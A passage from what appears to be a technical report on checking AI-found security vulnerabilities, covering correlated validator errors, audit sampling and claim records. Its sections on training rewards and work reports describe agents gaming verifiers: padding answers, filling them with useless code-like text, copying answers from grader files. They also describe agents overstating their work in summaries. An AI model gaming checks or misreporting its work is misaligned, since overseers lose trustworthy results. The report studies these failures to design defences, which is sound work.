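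Language models share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. With a separate collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

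These percentages don't apply directly to yes-or-no validators, because two such validators that are wrong about the same claim always give the same answer. How often both are wrong about the same claim is the rate that matters.

Wu and colleagues had several models judge the same 8,115 places in the image library Pillow. One run of GPT-5-mini flagged 78% of the places that the much more expensive GPT-5.5 flagged. Two runs of GPT-5-mini overlapped by 79%, so switching to a stronger model from the same company added hardly more variety than running the same model twice. Models from other companies differed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged eight places and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 36, against an average of 134 for GPT-5-mini. These figures measure how much the models agreed, not whether they made the same errors, because nobody established which of the flagged places were vulnerable.

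Rerunning the same model helps even less. Over ten runs, GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict every time on 93.1% of the places, so a majority vote would mostly have matched the first run. When verdicts did change, they tended to change together for places judged in the same batch, so it is better to judge each claim in a separate session.

A vote among different models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. Some of the shortfall probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote.

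Changing the method of checking may help more than changing the model, though the evidence is mixed. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal descriptions of what a program should do, either twice in one language or in two very different ones. Using different languages lowered the rate at which two wrong descriptions agreed, from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge still made correlated errors.

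*Theoria* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares a method that checks a solution step by step with two judges that assess the solution as a whole. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. Depending on the pair, both methods were wrong on 14–36% of the problems that at least one of them got wrong. About 9% of the solutions each method accepted were wrong. If these errors were independent, the overlap would be about 5%, so even these methods seem to share more mistakes than chance would produce.

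Running the code is a bigger change of method than any of these, since a model's misreading of a function doesn't affect whether the function crashes. Checks that run code can still fail together for other reasons. If the build script silently drops the sanitizer and only the sanitizer can detect the flaw, the crash check will find nothing and the patch test will pass every patch.

A pipeline's builders can measure how many mistakes a validator shares with an agent. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, tested whether a model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. It used only answers known to be wrong, so every acceptance was an error, and hid which model had written each answer. The same test would work with vulnerability claims that people have examined and rejected.

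### Cloudflare's two models

Cloudflare uses one model to discover flaws and a different one for later validation and triage. Within the discovery system, plain code first checks that the files a finding cites exist and that the proposed patch and test can be parsed. A separate agent, which can't file findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding.

Findings that survive go to the second system, whose model looks for duplicates, checks whether the bug is still in the latest code and judges whether an attacker could reach it in production. Cloudflare published the totals in June 2026.

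| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery system | 20,799 |
| Survived validation there | About 12,057 |
| In the second system, with findings from another tool | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineers | 7,245 |

Cloudflare describes the second model as an unbiased third party. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that description is too strong. The totals can't settle the question because they don't show how many false findings the second model caught after the first had accepted them. Using two models is still sensible, but much of the protection probably comes from the rule that a finding without a working PoC counts as fake.

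The share of findings rejected at the first validation stage has fallen from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to the better background information its agents now receive. The system also uses validation failures to rewrite the instructions for later searches. That should improve the findings, but it could also just make them better at passing the validator, and the rejection rate would fall either way.

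### Many attempts at the same check

Suppose a validator passes 0.1% of false claims. If an agent submits 100 false claims about the same target, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. This is the same formula as for intermittent flaws, with the false acceptance rate replacing the chance that a flaw triggers.

| False acceptance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
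|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |

These attempt counts are realistic. XBOW attacked each image in its Docker Hub campaign 100 times for each type of flaw, though not every attempt would have produced a claim.

Keeping the chance of a false pass to 1% over 100 attempts requires a false acceptance rate of about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a validator meets this rate, its developers would need to test it on about 30,000 false claims with no false passes. Few pipelines will ever have that many, and the claims would also have to resemble those that agents will submit.

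The formula assumes that false passes occur at random. Some do, such as when a busy server makes a database seem to pause, and running the check again will usually expose them. With a 0.1% chance of error each time, two false passes in a row would happen once in a million. A second run won't catch a loophole in the pass condition, because the same false claim will pass again. An agent that learns why each attempt failed may also find a loophole much sooner than the formula suggests.

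The pipeline should therefore record how many attempts came before a confirmation and use new random values, such as a fresh canary, for each attempt. It can report set-up problems to the agent, since a true claim may fail only because a password is missing. It should reveal much less about why a claim failed the pass condition, at least when the verdict affects the agent's score.

### Verdicts as training rewards

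In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score comes from a validator, training can teach the model to exploit any loophole that raises the score.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures this exactly, using a task in which a model sees whether an access policy allowed or blocked a request and must name the features that caused the decision. The ten features of a request have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute the correct reasons for every case. They trained a small model with several flawed verifiers and compared each verifier's score with the true one.

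One verifier checked only whether the features a model named were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, so the model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. On 96 held-out cases, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Someone who could see only the training scores would have preferred the worse model. A vulnerability validator would have the same weakness if it gave full credit to any report that listed the real flaw among many suspicions.

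Lenient verifiers did an estimated 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones with the same tendency to rank answers wrongly, though the margin of error is wide. The researchers' explanation is that a lenient verifier rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, while a strict one mostly wastes good attempts. This is an argument against loosening a validator to catch a few more real flaws if its verdicts will also serve as rewards.

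The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the original experiments, the model trained with the padding verifier ended up 0.22 below the one trained with the exact verifier. In ten further runs with other settings, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. None of the models had more than about four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

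Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the verifiers before training, using pairs of answers of known quality. The verifier that led to padding ranked the worse answer higher 21% of the time. Another, which used a language model to identify the features an answer cited, made this mistake 9% of the time. The one model they trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact verifier. Builders of a vulnerability pipeline can run a similar test with pairs of true and false claims, some of them padded, before they reward an agent for passing the pipeline's checks.

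*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as answering a question about the user's contacts. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a list that people prepared. Details such as an e-mail's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. When researchers at Meta used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no useful information, and the language model accepted these answers. Adding a check on the text's style stopped this.

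Gaia2's verifier combines exact comparisons with a language model's judgement. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs it passed were correct, compared with 53% when a language model judged everything using the same criteria, so the exact comparisons helped a great deal. But the 450 runs came from various models doing the tasks, and training a model against the verifier would favour the kinds of incorrect runs that it passes.

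Agents also exploit weak checks outside training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on long tasks that they could solve honestly, such as finding particular entries in a large log. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers among the grader's data and copied them. When it could no longer reach the grader's data, o3 solved the task honestly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but relied much less on reinforcement learning. The two differ in other parts of their training too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

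Exploits became more common when the honest solution took more work. On harder versions of the tasks, the rate rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The rate also jumped at the first step whose result the agent could not check itself. Hunting for vulnerabilities is hard, and an honest agent often finds nothing, so a low rate on easier tasks is not very reassuring.

Thaman also tried a set of precautions, including stricter checks on the output and less access to files. Together they reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models tested are old and newer ones may find subtler exploits, but the precautions are worth taking with any model because they reduced task success so little.

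### Cheap checks as filters

A check that shares some of the agent's mistakes can still save money if a better check follows it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them true, and an independent re-run costs $3 per claim, or $3,000 for all of them. If the agent's own model first reviews each claim for $0.10 and rejects half the false claims and two of the true ones, the pipeline re-runs only 548 claims, and the total cost falls to $1,744.

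Such a filter can't cause a false confirmation, because the re-run still tests every claim that passes it. If the agent learned to get everything past the filter, the only harm would be wasting $100. The main risk is that the filter discards true claims and nobody notices, so someone should check a random sample of the rejected claims as well as the accepted ones.

Language models may work better as filters than as final judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, and 60–65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. In a filter, accepting a wrong answer does less harm than rejecting a right one.

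Plain code costs even less to run and doesn't share a model's misreadings, but it can also discard real vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues' system used fixed rules to remove 21,584 of 30,594 candidate places in an old version of Pillow before a model looked at any. Pillow's developers later disclosed vulnerabilities in seven of the original places, two of which the rules had removed. The sample is very small, but losses at that rate could matter more than the savings.

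### How much independence each use requires

The more a verdict affects what happens to the agent or the software, the less influence the agent should have over it.

| Use of the verdict | Independence required |
|---|---|
| Deciding which lead the agent follows next | None, so the agent can check its own work |
| Discarding claims before a re-run | Little, if someone samples the rejected claims |
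| Reporting a flaw to a maintainer | The pipeline runs the PoC on untouched code, and a person who didn't rely on the agent's account reviews the result |
| Counting flaws or comparing agents | The pipeline runs the check, someone else writes the pass condition, and the agent can't alter the software or see hidden values |
| Merging a patch automatically | As for counting, with hidden tests and an attack on the patch by a different model |
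| Rewarding or training an agent | As for counting, with fresh values for each attempt, a validator tested in advance for leniency, and another check that never affects the reward |

Comparing agents takes particular care when a language model gives some of the verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. An agent could therefore gain an advantage just because its model comes from the same company as the validator. When running the code can't settle a verdict, evaluators should at least use validators from several companies and report the results separately.

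A company may also use the validator's verdicts as a reward without training a model. If it tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one with the most confirmed findings, it favours instructions that exploit the validator as well as instructions that find flaws. It should make the final choice using a check it did not use in the earlier comparisons, such as human review of a few dozen findings from each of the leading sets.

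## Choosing which findings people should audit

A loophole in an automated check doesn't show up in the check's own results. XBOW's script-injection validator gave its three false findings the same verdict as real ones. Exposing such errors takes an audit, in which a person investigates a claim from the start without relying on the pipeline's verdict. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how security engineers audit flaws that AI finds in open-source software. They reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, look for duplicates and reassess the severity. These steps address questions that most validators don't cover, such as whether the project ever promised to prevent the behaviour.

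An audit corrects the verdicts on the claims that people review. It can also show how often the pipeline is wrong about the claims that nobody reviews, but only if the reviewed claims are chosen at random. Reviewers who choose their own claims will probably pick the most alarming ones or the easiest to run, and the pipeline's error rate on those may be very different from its error rate on the rest. The pipeline should draw the sample with a random-number generator after its verdicts are final, and reviewers shouldn't see those verdicts until they have recorded their own.

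### How many claims to audit

The formula for intermittent flaws also applies to audits. If a share *q* of the accepted claims is false, *n* random audits will find at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A 95% chance of finding one requires 59 audits if *q* is 5% and 299 if *q* is 1%.

The same formula gives a limit on the error rate when the reviewers find nothing wrong. After *n* audits without an error, the rate is below

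1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*,

with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean audits thus put the error rate below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. Thirty clean audits only put it below about 10%.

Reviewers will usually find some errors. The table shows what they can conclude from 300 random audits.

| False claims found in 300 audits | Best estimate of the error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
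|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 7.6% |

Auditing a sample of 300 claims is about as informative for a backlog of 30,000 as for one of 3,000, so a large backlog is not a reason to skip sampling. The result applies only to the agent, the validators and the kind of software involved in producing that backlog, so a new model or a rewritten validator requires a new sample.

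### Rejected claims

Auditing only the accepted claims would miss every real flaw that the pipeline rejected. Suppose a pipeline accepts 300 of 1,000 claims and rejects 700. Reviewers audit 100 from each group and find four false claims among the accepted ones and six real flaws among the rejected ones. At those rates, the pipeline accepted about 12 false claims and rejected about 42 real flaws. It therefore missed about 13% of the 330 real flaws, even though 96% of the claims it accepted were correct.

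Losses of this kind can be large. CVE-Genie's developers found working exploits in 12 of the 50 failures they examined. When real flaws are rare among the rejected claims, a small sample will probably miss them all. If 1% of 20,000 rejected claims are real, the pipeline has missed 200 flaws, but 50 audits would more likely than not find none of them. Grouping the rejected claims by the reason for rejection helps auditors decide where to look. A claim that failed because the software didn't build is more promising to audit than one the pipeline refuted with specific evidence.

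In a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, reported in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026), nearly half of the security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees said they close or deprioritise findings without fully verifying them. Of these teams, 57% said that at least three-quarters of the findings they do check are real. Busy teams presumably check the most promising findings first, so this figure doesn't support the article's conclusion that there is little reason to think the unchecked findings are noise. Each team could estimate how many of its closed findings are real by auditing a random sample of them.

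### Dividing a fixed budget

Reviewers' time is better spent on the kinds of claim that machines check badly. To do this without spoiling the estimate, the pipeline divides the claims into groups, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's error rate by the number of claims in it. For a fixed number of audits, the overall estimate is most precise if the number in each group is proportional to

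*N* × √(*q* × (1 − *q*)),

where *N* is the number of claims in the group and *q* is a guess at its error rate.

Suppose a pipeline has accepted 800 memory errors based on sanitizer reports and 200 access-control flaws based on a language model's judgement. Perhaps 1% of the memory errors and 25% of the access-control flaws are false, and people have time to audit 100 findings.

| | Memory errors | Access-control flaws |
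|---|---|---|
| Claims | 800 | 200 |
| Guessed error rate | 1% | 25% |
| *N* × √(*q* × (1 − *q*)) | 80 | 87 |
| Audits in proportion to claims | 80 | 20 |
| Audits under the formula | 48 | 52 |

The access-control flaws make up a fifth of the claims but get about half of the audits. Splitting the audits in proportion to the number of claims would take about 164 audits to reach the same precision. If audit times differ between groups, each group's figure should also be divided by the square root of its time per audit. If a memory error takes one hour to audit and an access-control flaw takes four, 100 hours would cover about 31 memory errors and 17 access-control flaws.

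The guess of 1% for memory errors has some support. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that an earlier Claude model reported 112 Firefox bugs of this kind, all of which proved real. If those bugs were typical, the error rate would be below 2.6%. But a badly written harness can produce many false crashes, as happened with PromeFuzz, so every group needs a minimum number of audits in case the guess is wrong. If 10% of a group's findings were wrong, 29 audits would give reviewers a 95% chance of catching at least one.

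The best guesses about which types of flaw the model judges badly come from earlier audits, if the reviewers recorded their verdicts by type. The model's own acceptance rates are easily mistaken for this evidence. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports that the model accepted 25% of the suggested business-logic flaws, 15.8% of the access-control flaws and none of the nine SQL injections, but these figures don't show how often its verdicts were wrong for each type.

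The target project can matter as much as the type of flaw. In autumn 2026 Anthropic started OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects on Anthropic's machines and sends the findings to maintainers who have signed up. One of them, who writes as pancake, maintains radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake describes receiving 372 reports with reproducers and sanitizer logs, and spotting no false positives.

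The curl project enrolled at the end of October and had a very different experience, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. It received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity.

Pooling the two projects would give an error rate of about 5%, which wouldn't be accurate for either. Some of the difference may come from what each maintainer counted as a false positive. For example, curl's developers may decide that a crash has no security impact even though it happens exactly as reported. Reviewers need a written rule on whether such a crash is a false positive before they start, or their verdicts can't be added together.

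### Anthropic's disclosure figures

Anthropic sends some of the flaws that Claude finds in open-source software to six outside security firms. The firms reproduce each finding, decide whether it is real and write a report for the maintainer. On 2 November 2026 the totals were as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
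| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

It is tempting to read the 94.2% as the share of Claude's findings that are real. But 31,590 candidates had not been through the firms' review. If all of those were false, only 6,009 of the 37,966 would be valid, or 16%. If they were all real, the only false ones would be the 367 that the firms rejected, and 99% would be valid. In general, if a share *u* of the unreviewed candidates is valid, the share valid overall is

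(6,009 + *u* × 31,590) / 37,966.

| Valid among the unreviewed | Valid overall |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 94.2% | 94.2% |
| All | 99% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the published totals don't narrow the range. A random sample would have narrowed it, but the reviewed findings weren't a random sample because Anthropic prioritizes those of critical and high severity.

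The figures from May show how strong that preference was. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. On the same date, the firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities. So about 92% of the reviewed findings had a high or critical rating, compared with 27% of all the findings. People had examined about 28% of the highly rated findings and less than 1% of the others. (These shares are approximate, because Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the 1,752.)

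This could bias the result in either direction. Mythos may be more reliable about flaws it rates as serious, or it may rate some flaws highly because its analysis of them is wrong. Reviewers found 90.6% of the 1,752 highly rated findings valid. Subtracting these from the total leaves about 148 lower-rated findings, of which about 139, or 94%, were valid. This doesn't suggest that lower-rated findings are less likely to be valid, but someone also chose those 148 from nearly 17,000, so they may not be representative.

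The findings sent to the firms may also have been better than the average candidate, even before severity is considered. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. In the set-up that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe, a final Mythos agent reads each bug report and is asked to confirm that it is "real and interesting". The difference in quality would arise if most of the findings sent to the firms had passed such a filter and many of the other candidates had not.

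Between May and November, the share of reviewed findings judged valid rose from 90.8% to 94.2%. The firms reviewed another 4,476 findings in that time and judged 95.7% of them valid. The models may have improved, or Anthropic may have sent the firms a different mix of findings. Despite the additional reviews, the number of unreviewed findings grew from 21,119 to 31,590.

#### The 198 reports

Anthropic's earlier extrapolation had the same weakness. When it announced Mythos in April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote that outside experts had reviewed 198 vulnerability reports by hand. The experts' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers said that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

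Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that claims about thousands of flaws rested on "just 198 manual reviews". Reviewers agreed with Claude about severity in 89% of those reports. If the reports had been chosen at random, 198 would be enough to make that figure accurate to within about four percentage points, however many thousands of findings there were. But Anthropic's process at the time sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers, so the reports probably weren't a random sample. Agreement about severity also doesn't measure how often Claude reports a flaw that isn't there.

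The May figures suggest that the extrapolation was too optimistic. Of the 1,587 valid findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, reviewers kept 1,094 (69%) in that range. If the experts' 89% exact agreement had applied to these findings, at least 89% would have stayed there. The 198 reports may have included more lower-rated findings, so the two samples aren't fully comparable.

In May, Anthropic extrapolated again. Of the 1,752 findings reviewed, 62.4% were both valid and at least high in severity. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would meet both criteria. This is a better estimate than the one in April because it stays within a single group of findings, but it still assumes that the reviewed findings represent the other 4,450. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

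#### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Echo, the company that compared Mythos's severity ratings with those of maintainers, made the main objection to the May totals. According to Help Net Security, Echo thought the 1,900 reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the 90.8% may mostly reflect the quality of the best candidates. In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie had made a related point in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, calling the 89% agreement impressive but incomplete without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Both objections are right, and the later figures don't resolve them.

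In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubted the true-positive rate of 91.4% that Anthropic then claimed, because Anthropic's public ledger listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November, Infosecurity Magazine reports, 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates and another 419 were withdrawn.

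This objection is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic counts duplicates of real flaws as true positives, so a high true-positive rate is compatible with many duplicates. An entry can also be withdrawn because someone edited the finding's details, which creates a new entry. The ledger does show that the number of valid findings overstates the number of distinct flaws.

Anthropic defines the 94.2% rate as how often the outside firms judged a finding to be a real vulnerability. The rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because they fall outside the project's threat model. Anthropic adds that a firm may have made a mistake, and that the number of true positives "should only be taken as one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though patches are slow to arrive.

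A small random audit would resolve most of the remaining doubts. Suppose the firms reviewed 300 of the 31,590 other candidates, chosen at random, and found 210 valid. The estimated share of valid candidates overall would then be about 74%, give or take four points, instead of somewhere between 16% and 99%. The 300 audits would add less than 5% to the reviews the firms have already done.

### Checking the reviewers

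All of this assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. To measure how often they are wrong, the pipeline can seed the queue with claims already known to be true or false. A true claim could describe a flaw that the developers have fixed but not yet publicised, and a false one could be a convincing report about code that already contains the fix.

Suppose the reviewers accept 45 of 50 true seeds and 5 of 50 false ones. Let *s* be the share of true claims that they accept, here 90%, and *f* the share of false claims, here 10%. If they judge a share *v* of the ordinary claims valid, the corrected share is

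(*v* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With *v* = 80%, this gives (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 87.5%.

The correction matters most among rejected claims, where real flaws are rare. If only 2% of those claims are real, these reviewers would accept 11.6% of them, nearly six times the true share. The formula recovers the 2% only if *f* is accurate, and 50 seeds are too few to measure it well. Five acceptances in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. Whenever a reviewer accepts a rejected claim as real, a second reviewer should repeat the work before anyone extrapolates from the result.

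Seeds, the deliberately false reports added to the queue, work only if reviewers can't recognise them. They should have the same format as the agent's reports, and the agent's own model could write them. It is fair to tell reviewers that the queue contains seeds, as long as they don't learn which reports are seeds. The pipeline must remove every seed before it counts the findings or contacts a maintainer, since a false report would waste the maintainer's time.

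Having two people review the same claim helps, because a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong or the rule is unclear. It doesn't replace seeding, because reviewers who agree may both have made the same mistake.

### Making false claims unprofitable

Random audits can also discourage false claims. Suppose an accepted claim earns its maker a gain *g*, and a false claim that an audit exposes brings a penalty *L* instead. If reviewers audit a share *a* of the accepted claims, a false claim that has passed the automated checks brings on average

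(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *L*.

This is negative, so the claim loses money or points, when

*a* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

| Penalty compared with the gain | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | More than 50% |
| 4 times | More than 20% |
| 9 times | More than 10% |
| 99 times | More than 1% |

If audits catch only a share *d* of the false claims they cover, the audit rate must be 1/*d* times as high. If reviewers catch 80% and the penalty is nine times the gain, the rate must exceed 12.5%.

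The audit rate must be high enough to deter false reports in every group that the agent can choose. In the earlier example, reviewers audited 52 of the 200 reported access-control flaws but only 48 of the 800 reported memory errors, or 6%. If the penalty were nine times the gain, the agent would gain on average by falsely reporting memory errors. To prevent this, the pipeline's owner could audit more than 80 of the 800 reports or raise the penalty to 16 times the gain.

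With very large penalties, reviewers can audit very few claims, but agents are also punished heavily when reviewers mistakenly reject true ones. Suppose reviewers audit 10% of claims and wrongly reject 10% of the true claims they audit. If the penalty were 99 times the gain from an accepted claim, a true claim would earn nothing on average, and agents would have no reason to report anything.

Whether an AI agent would respond to any of this depends on how people use the audit results. A language model that is only carrying out a task loses nothing when an auditor rejects its claim a week later. Telling it about the audits may change what it reports, but the formula doesn't predict this, so it needs testing. The formula becomes relevant if developers use the results as rewards in training, or if a company uses them to choose between models or sets of instructions.

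Rare penalties are a poor training signal, even when they are large enough to offset the average gain from false claims. At an audit rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 false claims in a row go unaudited and are all rewarded. Some training methods also limit extreme rewards, which would shrink a penalty of 99 times the gain, so false claims would again raise the agent's average reward. A higher audit rate with a moderate penalty is safer. Some audits should never affect the reward, so that they remain a fair measure of how often the agent's claims are false.

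The people who sell or operate an agent will often respond to audits and penalties more predictably than the agent does. A customer who pays for each confirmed finding can write the audit rate and the penalty for failed audits into the contract, which gives the supplier a reason to remove doubtful claims before delivery.

### Reviewing everything

Some teams avoid the sampling problem by having a person check every finding before they report it. GitHub Security Lab, which looks for flaws in other people's open-source software, ran its AI system on 40 repositories. The model flagged 1,003 possible flaws and kept 139 of them. Removing duplicates left 91, all of which the team inspected.

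| Human verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| False positive | 20 (22%) |
| Real but of low severity | 52 (57%) |
| Serious enough to report | 19 (21%) |

Maintainers who received all 91 reports would have had to read nearly four unwanted ones for each useful one. None of the 20 false positives looked invented. The code was in the reported location, and the team could follow the argument and try the suggested attack. The attacks failed for reasons such as a browser's built-in protection or another layer of login checks. A quick reading would probably not have been enough to reject these reports.

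The team later added an automatic step to remove low-severity findings. It removed roughly half of them, but it also marked as low severity a couple of borderline flaws that the team had reported. The team could notice this error only because it had earlier human verdicts for comparison.

In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli says that maintainers fix 95% of what his team reports. He credits manual validation, the proof of concept in every report and the team's help with fixes. The team also leaves out most low-severity flaws, which presumably raises the figure too.

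Patch the Planet applies full review on a larger scale. Dozens of engineers from the security company Trail of Bits worked on it with OpenAI's models and reviewed every security issue by hand before submitting it. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, and that maintainers had already merged 37 of the changes. These totals include tests and new features as well as security fixes. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, fixed eight privately reported problems within hours.

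One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* rated the reports above any others the project received that year. Trail of Bits chose the quotation, so it is no more representative than Anthropic's reviewed findings, but it is consistent with the speed of the fixes.

The company concludes that finding flaws is now easier than confirming them, rating them and getting them fixed. Its engineers found that good documentation reduces this later work. The security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. A file listing which documents the models should consult gave the most consistent results.

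Reviewing every finding is hardly practical when there are very many. At two hours each, Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates would take one person about 35 years of working time, while a random sample of 300 would take about four months. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November dashboard shows only 3,225 direct reports, because Anthropic had since withdrawn some and found that many of the findings it had already sent to maintainers duplicated others.

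It is reasonable for people to review every finding before it goes to an outside maintainer who hasn't agreed to take raw output, and to sample the rest, including what the model discards before a person sees it. GitHub's team inspected every finding that reached it but published no human verdicts on the 864 suggestions that the model rejected. If 2% of those were real flaws, the model discarded about 17, nearly as many as the 19 that the team reported.

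## Comparing an agent's account of a session with the record

An agent usually ends a session by writing a summary, and a busy reader may read nothing else. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 such reports from developers' sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Often the agent had done real work and then overstated it. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version. These were ordinary programming sessions, so the rate for vulnerability hunting may differ.

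### The claim record

A pipeline needs a record that the agent can't revise. The pipeline should create an entry for each claim as soon as the agent makes it, and then only add to that entry.

| Part of the entry | Contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A hash of the claim and its input files, with the time of arrival | Pipeline |
| Evidence | The PoC, the expected effect and the output of the agent's own runs | Agent |
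| Verdicts | Each result, with the date, the version of the check and the record of the run | Pipeline |
| Group | Other claims that share the flaw, and the method of grouping | Pipeline |
| Audit | A human verdict, with reasons | Reviewer |
| Withdrawal | Who withdrew the claim, when and why | Whoever withdrew it |

If the agent later changes the expected effect from "a write past the end of the block" to "a crash", the hash no longer matches, and the pipeline treats the result as a new claim.

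When someone finds a loophole in a check, a pipeline that recorded the check's version can look up every claim the old version accepted and test it again. Recording versions also keeps people from comparing confirmation rates that came from different checks.

Withdrawn claims have to stay in the record, and those withdrawn after a failed check should still count as failures. Otherwise, an agent could raise its confirmation rate by deleting its failures. If an agent makes 40 claims and the pipeline confirms 20, its rate is 50%, but erasing 15 of the failures would raise it to 80%.

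The agent also needs a way to pass on a lead it hasn't proved. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, tells them to label each claim as verified, suspected or rejected, and to list the parts of the target they did not test. The pipeline can then measure separately how often "verified" claims fail.

A simple first test is whether the record contains any tool output for a claim. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a system that applied this test to its own findings. For 89% of them, it had stored the full command, the raw output and an interpretation. It demoted six findings to "unconfirmed" because the model had written them up without running a tool. The test doesn't check whether the output supports the claim.

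### Summary, log and verdicts

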